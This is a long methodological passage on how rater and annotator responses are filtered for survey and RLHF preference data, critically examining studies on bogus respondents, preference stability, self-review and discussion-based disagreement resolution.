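Pew's more recent work compares three stricter methods. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, applied each of them to the same 11,114 respondents:

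- trap questions, to which the true answer is almost certainly no, such as whether the respondent has visited the International Space Station;
- a commercial prescreening service, which asks a few questions and inspects written answers and device data;
- matching names and addresses to a register of voters.

The order effect in the table is how much more often people picked an answer when it came first in the list. Among attentive people it should be close to zero.

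| Method | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Voter matching | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Trap questions catch people who say yes to everything, so some of the fall from 7% to 1% follows automatically. The reduction in the order effect is better evidence that the questions work. Prescreening removed more than twice as many people for about the same benefit on these two measures, so it probably removed many sincere ones. Voter matching made the data worse because it treated a wish for privacy as a sign of fraud. About half of the respondents declined to give a name and address, and they were more careful than those who agreed.

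### Answers written by AI

Researchers built attention checks to catch people who don't read the questions, but a language model reads the whole question and follows instructions. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, AI agents that fill in surveys by themselves can pass nearly all conventional quality checks, so passing one is weaker evidence of an attentive person than it used to be. Survey designers can't count on software that detects machine-written text either. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily recognised simple uses of AI but did little better than chance when a program imitated a whole respondent.

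Estimates of how common AI responses are in online surveys vary widely. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed tests meant to detect AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, funded a study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies and about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that this study recruited people with high approval ratings and that outside researchers can't check its detection tool.

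Some of these answers may still express a person's opinion. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) insist on separating people who use AI to help with their answers from programs that answer on their own. Two of these researchers have worked for or advised Prolific. The nurse's objection is still genuine dissent if she has a chatbot tidy up her explanation, but a program that answers alone represents no participant.

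Agreement scores are unlikely to catch AI raters. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and polling (2026) mentions studies in which AI-generated answers understated how much the public disagrees. If AI raters favour the common answer in the same way, a filter based on agreement will keep them and remove the nurse. Recruitment offers better protection, because people can make little money from automated answers when a panel invites them by post and gives each of them one account.

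### Reporting results with and without exclusions

A designer who removes raters can at least show how much difference it makes. The usual advice is to write down the exclusion rule before seeing the answers, then report the result with and without the excluded people. Suppose 71% of answers are yes with a minimum response time of five seconds, and 76% with a minimum of ten. If the rule wasn't fixed in advance, a company that wants to report "over 75%" could choose the ten-second minimum and present the choice as data cleaning.

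It also helps to report how the excluded people answered. In the painkiller case, a rule unrelated to opinion would remove about seven yes answers for every three no answers. If the designer's rule removes ten people who all said no, the designer should re-examine it, though the imbalance could also mean that careless people favour one answer.

The two results don't show which is closer to the truth. Mercer's respondents had just voted in the 2024 presidential election, and before any exclusions they split evenly between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Excluding people who failed trap questions put Harris three points ahead, and prescreening put her six ahead, but Trump had won by about two. Bogus respondents had tended to say they voted for the winner, which had hidden a surplus of Harris voters among the sincere ones. Removing bad answers made the estimate worse, and Mercer could tell only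 because the election result was known, whereas ratings of chatbot replies have no such benchmark.

Fixing a rule in advance does not make it fair. A rule that excludes anyone who agrees with the others less than 75% of the time still removes dissenters. Other researchers can discover that it did so only if the designer marks the excluded answers instead of deleting them. Fleisig and colleagues had to leave out 20 datasets, and for several of these the excluded answers no longer existed or were no longer available.

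## Asking the same person the same question again

A participant can pass every attention check and still have no opinion on the question. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier and later answers were only weakly related, and many people seemed to answer almost at random. They probably had no settled view and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

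Later researchers gave another reason why answers change. The political scientist John Zaller argued that people hold a mix of considerations on an issue and answer from whichever come to mind at the time. The psychologist Paul Slovic similarly argued that people often construct their preferences while answering. For example, people choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when they hear that 10% die. They may also pick A over B in a direct choice but score B higher on a scale. An answer constructed this way may change next week, but it still draws on the person's own considerations.

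*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to AI training. It sorts raters' answers into four types and recommends a different treatment for each.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task demanded an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together from whatever stood out at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
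| Measurement artifact | A fault in the process, such as a confusing scale or inattention | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a fully settled one | Train on it, and represent disagreement |

They looked for these types in two datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the replies with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100.

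Ghafouri and colleagues searched each dataset for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

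In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One constructed preference involved a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The same person scored it 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

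### How many of these were repeats?

According to an appendix to the paper, only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs counted as inconsistent were repeated questions, in which a person scored the same reply twice. In the other 71, people scored two different replies, and preferring one to the other is not inconsistent.

The same problem probably also affects the paper's claim that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure is hard to reconcile with 20% overall, but it is close to the 55% reported in an appendix for a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs. PRISM participants scored up to four models' replies to each opening prompt, so a search for similar prompts would find many different replies to the same prompt.

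Even the 44 identical pairs may not all show a change over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two replies from the same model together, and the two could be identical. One of the 44 pairs is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which a participant wrote partway through a conversation about investing. The participant probably saw both copies on the screen together, because it is unlikely that they typed that sentence in two conversations and received the same reply both times.

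The scores for that pair were 100 and 50. Kirk and colleagues report a spike at exactly 50, where the slider stayed if nobody moved it. Four of the nine identical pairs or sets that Ghafouri and colleagues print as examples include a 50, including the "Hello" exchange. Some of these people may have scored one copy and ignored the other.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of any request. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of these pairs. In one of these four pairs, the first prompt asked how a school records grades, and the second asked what personal details it records about pupils. Raters scored the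 second 23 points higher on average. By the appendix's counts, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations were differences of this kind, in the direction the researchers considered correct.

The other three pairs come closer to a test of wording, though a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. On these, 17% of the observations differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. That person's scores are hard to defend, but raters as a group scored the first request 15 points higher, so many may have seen a difference that the researchers did not. Someone who knows little about reactors could take "maximise power" for an ordinary engineering goal.

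### Who decides that a preference is implausible

Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair a non-attitude only if they judged that its content gave "no plausible basis" for a preference. They made this judgment about all 18 pairs that involved greetings, thanks and the like, and about seven of the eight that involved factual questions. The close match between content and type was almost guaranteed because they used the content to assign the types, yet they present it as evidence that the types are meaningful.

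A participant could well have a preference about a greeting. They might find "Hi there!" too chirpy, or grow tired of it by the third conversation. They might also enter the wrong score by accident, and the classification can't separate these slips from missing opinions. The researchers recognised inattention only where the reply was plainly broken, as when a chatbot repeated the user's message word for word and someone scored it 91. If the same person entered a wrong score for "Hello" by accident, it would be classified as a non-attitude.

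Ghafouri and colleagues answer this objection by saying that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, but they give no figures. Passing is also weak evidence of attention, as Pew's bogus respondents showed.

The 44 pairs also give little support to the paper's larger claim, that answers without real preferences are common on the value questions that matter most for AI. Only four of the pairs involved contested values, and the researchers classed none of those as non-attitudes. They do not report how many identical pairs received similar scores, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the 44.

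### What happens when the inconsistent raters go

The paper's most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To identify these raters, the researchers used a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. For one rater and one theme, such as harm to children, it is

variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of the rater's scores.

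The random sets contain as many scores as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as they do overall, and a low ratio means the rater scores everything in the theme alike. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of valid preferences. But the PluriHarms prompts range from harmless to harmful by design, so a rater who gives 90 to every prompt that mentions children will have a lower ratio than one who carefully separates the innocent prompts from the dangerous ones.

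Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher, on average, than those above it. The paper's abstract describes this difference as the shift in the mean rating when the inconsistent raters are filtered out. But the two groups are about equal in size, so dropping one would move the overall mean by only about half as much, six to seven points.

The 18.6% needs a similar correction. An appendix describes simulated panels of five raters who vote on each of the 150 prompts. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 verdicts (11%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. The researchers also don't report how many verdicts would change if they dropped a random half of the raters. Some would, because replacing even one rater can change the result of a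 close vote.

Strict raters may look consistent only because their scores are near the top of the scale and have little room to vary. Dividing by each rater's own variance helps with people who score everything near the top, but not with people who score only the risky prompts there, as an invented example shows.

| Rater | Scores for five risky prompts on one theme | Scores for five harmless prompts | Inconsistency ratio |
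|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.13 |

Neither rater has contradicted themselves, and the lenient one has made finer distinctions. The appendices report no test for this effect, although it could have occurred, since two prompts about gaining children's trust online averaged 86 and 80. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency ratio and mean harm score was −0.65, and some unknown part of that could come from scores bunching at the top of the scale.

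Whatever the cause, removing these raters changes the policy. They are more permissive than the others, so a chatbot trained on the remaining ratings would tend to refuse more requests. A company that wants a stricter chatbot should defend the stricter standard openly rather than introduce it as data cleaning. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by their measure would improve a reward model.

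### Removing noise without removing people

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) made better use of repeated answers in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, to estimate how many people would agree with a classifier, such as a program that sorts comments into toxic and harmless. Developers usually test a classifier against the majority's label for each comment, which hides everyone who disagreed. Testing it against every individual answer would count people's mistakes as disagreement.

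Their solution is to estimate each annotator's primary label, meaning the label that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times. The method has three steps:

1. Use questions that annotators answered more than once to estimate the flip probability, which is the chance that a given answer differs from the annotator's primary label.
2. Use this probability to work out how the primary labels for each item are probably divided.
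3. Compare the classifier's single decision on each item with the primary labels of all the annotators.

In the painkiller case, a classifier that calls the chatbot's reply acceptable agrees with the majority and gets full marks for that item. If the flip probability is 10%, the repeat-answer formula implies that about 75 of the 100 participants actually consider the reply acceptable, so the classifier's decision goes against the views of about 25.

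The correction was large for contested tasks. On a well-known test of toxic comments, developers had reported a ROC AUC of 0.95. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues calculated that even a perfect predictor of the majority's label would score only 0.73 against the primary labels. The correction made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in pictures. Most of the disagreement about toxicity therefore remains after allowing for people who change their answers.

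Everyone, including the nurse, keeps their vote under this method. But a primary label is only a person's habitual answer, so the method also treats a habitual misreading as a primary label. Many datasets also lack repeated questions. For those, the researchers approximate the flip probability from the pattern of answers across items and annotators, which is less direct evidence.

Once the noise is gone, someone still has to choose between the remaining sides. In a follow-up, *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) object that a majority vote makes this choice implicitly and overrides minority groups. They propose that designers state whose labels the system should follow, much as a court decides who sits on a jury.

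### Ten rounds of choosing who gets a kidney

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies designed to test whether people change their minds, which PRISM and PluriHarms were not built to do. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

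Three of the repeated pairs were easy and three were controversial. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain five years of life, had waited seven years and had no elderly dependents. Patient B would gain ten years, had waited three and had two elderly dependents, but was obese. Participants chose A 72% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of occasions on which a person made their own more frequent choice. In the second study, it was 99% or higher for the three easy pairs and 86 to 88% for the controversial ones. Across both studies, people departed from their usual choice on controversial pairs about 10 to 18% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin on 20 occasions would average a stability of about 59%, so these people weren't guessing.

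The 72 to 28 split is close to the one in the painkiller case, so it gives a rough idea of how often a minority answer in such a split reflects genuine dissent. Stability for this pair was 88%, so people departed from their usual choice 12% of the time. If everyone was equally likely to do so, the repeat-answer formula implies that about 79% of participants usually favoured A. About a third of the choices for B would then have come from people who usually favoured A, and two thirds from people who persistently favoured B.

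Few of these changes look like slips. After each choice in the second study, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They did so less than 2% of the time, even on the controversial pairs. Someone who clicked on the wrong patient would have seen the mistake in this window, unless they clicked through the warning, but someone who had misread a patient's details would not have, because the window named only "Patient A" or "Patient B".

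Carelessness isn't a good explanation either. The researchers discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient who would lose ten years of life by receiving it. Careless people would also have been erratic on the easy pairs, but participants changed their answers more on pairs they found difficult and took longer over, as one would expect if they saw good reasons on both sides.

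Designers who want to score raters by their consistency can ask them some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. This adds a modest cost. At 50 cents per answer, 500 repeats in a project with 10,000 answers would cost $250. But 20 repeats are too few to measure one person's consistency well. A rater who changes 10% of their answers in the long run has about a 13% chance of changing four or more out of 20, which would make them look at least twice as erratic as they are. A rater can also look less reliable than another just because their repeats included more hard cases.

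### The same replies in a different format

People may also answer differently when the form of the question changes. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students label 720 pairs of chatbot replies in two formats. The pairs came from an Anthropic dataset used for RLHF. In one format, the students scored each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies, picked the better one or neither, and noted how large the difference was. The same two students labelled each pair in both formats, at different times and in a different order. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

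To compare the formats, the researchers treated the reply with the higher score as the preferred one, and equal scores as no preference.

| Comparison | Same preference | Same, or at least one had no preference |
|---|---|---|
| One student, scoring against choosing | 60% | 88% |
| Two students, both scoring | 54% | 86% |
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 81% |

By the first measure, students agreed with themselves across formats about as often as two students agreed when both were choosing. Weighted kappa, which counts an opposite preference as worse than a missing one, shows a larger gap, with 0.50 for one student across formats and about 0.4 for two students in one format.

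A change of format therefore matters, but the study can't show how much. In 12% of cases, a student preferred one reply when scoring and the other when choosing. The students never repeated a format, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway. In the kidney study, where the format stayed the same, people departed from their usual choice about as often on hard cases. In another 28% of cases, a student had a preference in one format and none in the other. That needn't be a contradiction, because someone can give two good replies a 4 each and still prefer one when they see both together.

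Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that only about a quarter of the pairs of replies that students disagreed about most in one format were among the most disputed in the other. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. Some of the mismatch is probably chance, because only two students judged each pair and a single changed answer can move a pair on or off the list. Even so, a designer who sets aside "ambiguous" items after one round of labelling might have set aside different ones with another format.

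### What a stable answer shows

Repeating the painkiller question to the 30 people who said no would affect them differently, depending on why they said it.

| Reason for the first no | Likely answer the second time |
|---|---|
| A slip | Yes |
| Careless clicking | Either, or no again if the participant always presses the same button |
| A misread question | No, until the participant notices the misreading |
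| A false belief about the safe limit | No, until the participant learns the correct limit |
| No opinion | Either |
| A different reading of "acceptable" | No |
| Different values | No, or either if the participant finds it a close call |

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the designer meant something else. A participant who sincerely sees both sides may fail the same checks. A designer who accepts only stable answers would then keep the misreading and discard the sincere answer.

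Unstable answers can still be useful. Suppose a participant weighs the accuracy of the dose against the missing referral and says yes three times out of four. The designer could record this as a weak preference for yes, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible. But a participant with no opinion who happens to press yes three times out of four leaves the same record.

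## Asking for reasons and letting people review their own labels

A designer could try to tell these two participants apart by asking why they said yes. The first could mention the dose and the missing referral, while the second would have little to say. Reasons can also reveal a misreading that repeating the question would not. For example, someone who explains that "users shouldn't ask about this" has evidently judged the user's message instead of the reply. People can also reread their written reasons later and check whether they still agree with them.

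Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *VARIERR NLI* to separate errors from human label variation. They built the VariErr dataset mentioned earlier, in which annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers.

1. Each annotator labelled 500 pairs of sentences. If the first sentence is true, the second may be true as well (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Annotators could give several labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 answers, each a label with an explanation.
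2. At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 answers, their own included, without seeing who had written them. They said whether each explanation made sense for its label, and could also answer "I don't know".
3. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still upheld their own explanation.

According to the first sentence of one item, a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents each for preprints (advertising inserts). The second sentence is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

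| Label | Explanation, shortened | Its author, later | The other three, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | $5 for a piece of newspaper | rejects it | all reject it |
| Neutral | The text gives only the lowest price | upholds it | all uphold it |
| Neutral | The text doesn't give the maximum | upholds it | all uphold it |
| Contradiction | It says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | rejects it | two uphold it, one rejects it |

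Entailment and contradiction are both errors here, because the annotators who chose them took them back. But Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried peer review, which keeps an answer if at least two of the other three annotators uphold it. Contradiction is a valid label by that standard.

### Authors and peers as judges

The table compares the two standards over the whole dataset. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

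| | Before review | Upheld by the author | Upheld by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,933 | 1,712 (88.6%) | 1,601 (82.8%) |
| Labels, counting each once per item | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Agreement | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Items that lost at least one answer | | 37.6% | 51.6% |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe the 37.6% as items with self-identified errors, which seems to be a looser definition of error than the one in step 3. Only 129 labels lost the support of everyone who had given them, so at most 129 of the 500 items (26%) can contain an error in the strict sense. In the other cases, an annotator doubted an answer while somebody else still stood by the same label. Sometimes the doubt was only about the explanation. For example, one annotator answered "I don't know" when reviewing their own reason for the label "contradiction" but upheld three other people's reasons for the same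 label.

The rise in agreement to 0.69 is also less informative than the rise to 0.50. Peer review removes the answers that most of the other annotators reject, so the remaining answers are bound to agree better. The rise to 0.50 came from annotators deciding only about their own answers.

Authors upheld more answers than peers did, but the difference of about six percentage points hides much larger disagreements in both directions. The published counts make it possible to work these out for the neutral label. Authors, peers or both rejected 153 of the 977 neutral answers:

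- in 92 cases, the author defended the answer and the peers rejected it;
- in 35 cases, the author withdrew an answer that the peers upheld;
- in 26 cases, both rejected it.

If the author is the judge, the 92 answers are genuine dissent and the 35 are errors, and if the peers are the judges, the reverse is true. The nurse in the painkiller case would presumably stand by her no, so self-review would keep it. Peer review might or might not keep it, depending on how the people who said yes understood their job. They could uphold her reason as sensible without sharing her view, just as two annotators upheld the contradiction in the newspaper item although they had chosen other labels. Or they could reject it because they disagreed, which would make peer review little more than another majority vote.

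Annotators differed widely in how they understood the task. In an item about a man named Tommy and a falling picture, one annotator accepted all five explanations, even though these supported three incompatible labels. Another rejected all five, including their own.

Self-review has a similar weakness, because some people take back their answers more readily than others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* found that the chance of a withdrawal depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. By its estimates, a typical annotator withdrew about 7% of their answers, compared with 21% for someone one standard deviation more self-critical and 2% for someone one standard deviation less self-critical. These estimates come from only four people, but the problem is general, because self-review gives an error rate of zero to anyone who never admits a mistake and can make a modest person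 look careless.

In the same analysis, the odds that an annotator departed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on clear ones, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own answer were about a third lower. That is what one would expect if many minority answers to ambiguous items were deliberate interpretations. The ninefold figure is partly circular, however, because the researchers used the pattern of annotations to decide which items were ambiguous.

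### Using software to find the errors

The first round took each annotator about 26 hours and the second another 15, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether automated methods could find the 129 errors instead. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

| Method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| GPT-3.5, judging the explanations | 21 |
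| Datamaps, which flags labels that a small language model finds hard to learn | 24 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowdworkers | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 42 |
| GPT-4, judging the explanations | 46 |
| Fewest peers upholding the explanations | 47 |

GPT-4 nearly matched the peers, partly because it could read the explanations, which Datamaps could not. But even on the best list, 53 of the 100 labels still had someone defending them, so a designer who deleted all 100 would have removed more defended labels than errors.

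These models are now several generations old. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) repeated the test in *EVADE* with newer Llama and Qwen models, which wrote their own explanations for every label and then scored them. The best version found 31 errors in its top 100. The newer models had a harder task than GPT-4, so this result doesn't show that they were worse judges. A model may come up with a decent argument for a label that the annotator chose for a bad reason.

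Zuo and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn. They trained small language models on VariErr and had them predict how 100 crowdworkers had split on other items. The gap between predicted and actual splits (measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match) was about 0.17 with all the labels and 0.25 without the withdrawn ones. Removing the labels that the language models had rejected usually widened the gap less, but it narrowed the gap in only one of 24 comparisons. A second measure, based on which labels the trained models predicted, improved in all 24.

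The withdrawn labels may still have been invalid. Each remaining label on an item had an equal share in the training data, so removing labels made the data more one-sided. The crowdworkers' answers also included mistakes that nobody had reviewed, and a model trained on cleaner labels does not score higher for leaving those mistakes out.

More recent work mostly uses language models to choose which cases people should review. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the three models disagreed about an utterance, the less often their majority label matched the experts' label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) proposes sending people the texts on which models disagree. It warns against treating a model's disagreement with a human coder as an error,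 because human coders are often divided on the same texts. This approach finds hard cases, but people still have to decide whether an odd answer is a mistake or a different view.

On factual questions, a second look often turns up a mistake. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) examined AI-written medical answers for false statements and sent sections to a further review mainly because annotators had disagreed with one another (402 sections) or with GPT-5 (389). The reviewers found an error in most of the sections, so anyone who had passed those sections had missed something. A further review would also help with the participant who has the wrong safe limit in mind, but no fact-check can settle the nurse's objection.

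### Reasons for disagreeing about chatbot replies

The VariErr annotators gave their own reasons, but most datasets used in RLHF contain only the choices, so Zhang and colleagues had to infer the reasons by reading the replies. They sorted the causes of disagreement into four groups. The columns show each cause's share of the sampled disagreements in their two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The shares add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes.

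| Group | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| | One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
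| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in a reply | 14% | 24% |

For example, one user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described what such a server does, and the other showed only a command prompt. Raters could reasonably prefer either, depending on what they thought the user wanted. The differences over refusals probably come from the kinds of requests in MultiPref, since some are from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness.

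Assigning causes also required judgment. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 new examples from each dataset, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

The last group covers mistakes in the replies, although Zhang and colleagues called it "Genuine Errors" in an earlier abstract. They explain that such mistakes can be hard to spot and that raters may differ over how much they matter. A rater who overlooked a false claim would probably change their choice if someone pointed it out. Another rater may have noticed the claim and still preferred the reply because the rest was clearer. The 14% and 24% figures include both kinds of rater, and the only way to separate them is to ask.

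Instead of writing an explanation, raters can highlight the words on which they based their label, as annotators did for the HateXplain dataset. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looked at posts in that dataset that some annotators had called hateful and others merely offensive. Most pairs of annotators who disagreed had highlighted largely the same words, and a noticeable number had highlighted exactly the same ones. This is good evidence that they hadn't overlooked the decisive words. But one of them may still have pressed the wrong button afterwards, or they may have understood "hateful" differently.

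Having people pick a reason from a list reveals less. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of chatbot replies and had them choose a reason such as "more accurate" or "more concise". The link between the reasons they chose and their agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Raters who agreed were more likely to have reread a reply, while those who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two. The paper interprets the back-and-forth as indecision, but a rater who sees merits in both replies might also go back and forth.

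### Which disagreements discussion resolves

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 workers on Mechanical Turk to find out when discussing reasons resolves a disagreement. Some workers decided whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. Others used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

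The workers first answered alone. The researchers then put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, though some groups shrank to two people with opposite views. After two rounds of text chat under pseudonyms, each worker answered again without seeing the others' new answers. They could also declare the case "irresolvable". The researchers counted a disagreement as resolved only if everyone in the group gave the same label in the end.

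Groups were less likely to reach agreement if their members attributed the dispute to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. Suppose a group in which nobody gives any of these reasons has a 50% chance of agreeing. By the study's estimates, the chance falls to about 10% if all members blame personal taste, and to about 19% if they all blame a vague definition or all blame contradictory evidence.

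These figures can't safely be used to predict which disputes are worth discussing, because the workers chose the reasons after the discussion. A group that has just failed to agree may decide that the question was subjective because they failed. The type of task made no significant difference, even though judging sarcasm is the more subjective of the two tasks. Workers said they had settled cases by rereading the definition, pointing out details others had overlooked or correcting false assumptions. A participant who noticed an error of this kind would withdraw it.

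Resolving a disagreement doesn't guarantee the right answer either. On sentences with a known answer, groups that reached agreement were more often wrong if their members thought the case needed more expertise, and more often right if the dispute was about missing context. In the painkiller case, three people who don't know the safe limit could convince one another of a wrong limit.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) instead uses discussion to produce a guideline for similar future cases, which participants write after explaining the criteria behind their judgments. If the painkiller group agreed that an acceptable reply must recommend a pharmacist, later raters would no longer disagree because they interpreted "acceptable" differently. But if the group decided that no referral was necessary, the nurse's objection would count as an error from then on, although nobody had shown that she was wrong.

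### Noticing an error or following the majority

When people change their answers after seeing what others think, they may have noticed a mistake, or they may not want to be the odd one out. Either way, the designer sees a no turn into a yes. Economists face a related problem when they ask people to revise inconsistent choices between lotteries.

VariErr kept its annotators anonymous to reduce social pressure, but they could still see how many explanations supported each label. In the newspaper item, the annotator who withdrew the contradiction label had just read two explanations for neutral. One correctly pointed out that the text mentions only how low the price can be. The annotator may have been persuaded by this argument or by seeing that two people had chosen neutral.

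The answer is clearer for another item, whose first sentence says that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness and whose second says that they will be delighted by it. Two annotators had argued for neutral and only one for entailment, on the grounds that savouring something implies delight. One of the two who argued for neutral later rejected both explanations for that label and upheld the one for entailment. That annotator moved away from the most common label, so following the majority can't explain the change.

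Schaekermann and colleagues more directly tested the effect of seeing a majority. Besides the main groups, 24 workers reconsidered their answers without any new information, and 26 saw who disagreed with them but couldn't discuss it. Only workers who discussed their answers became measurably more accurate, which suggests that the arguments helped, rather than the vote count alone.

The two comparison groups were small, though, and accuracy is a poor measure of conformity. If the majority is wrong about as often as it is right, people who always follow it will be about as accurate as before. The researchers also promised workers 50 cents for each case in which everyone in the group gave the expert answer. Since nobody could earn this bonus alone, it gave dissenters a reason to switch to the majority's answer.

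Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups of three were about as likely to adopt the original majority's answer as not to, and they conclude that their method discourages groupthink. But the groups that didn't adopt it include those that never reached agreement. The result would be the same if half the groups adopted the majority's answer, the other half failed to agree, and no dissenter persuaded anyone.

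*Cicero* (2018) is better evidence that arguments can change minds for good reasons. Its system has crowdworkers discuss a case over several turns, and was designed to let a single dissenter lead the others to the right answer. On a word-association task, it raised individual accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. A majority vote among three workers with the same initial accuracy and independent errors would have been right only about 74% of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from the training that workers received beforehand.

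In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts independently, then discussed the cases on which they differed and reached agreement on nearly all of them. With only two people, there was no majority to follow. In 69% of the label changes, an expert who had at first seen no contradiction accepted that there was one. We would expect this if one expert had noticed something and shown it to the other, though one may have deferred to the other in some cases.

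People can also correct themselves without contact with others. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, showed people their own earlier answers and let them revise. Average accuracy rose from 83% to 88% on multiple-choice mathematics questions and from 38% to 40% on questions about the order and timing of events. People's answers also got closer to the star ratings that film reviewers had given. Answers become more alike when more people find the correct one, so a rise in agreement after a review doesn't prove that anyone gave in to pressure.

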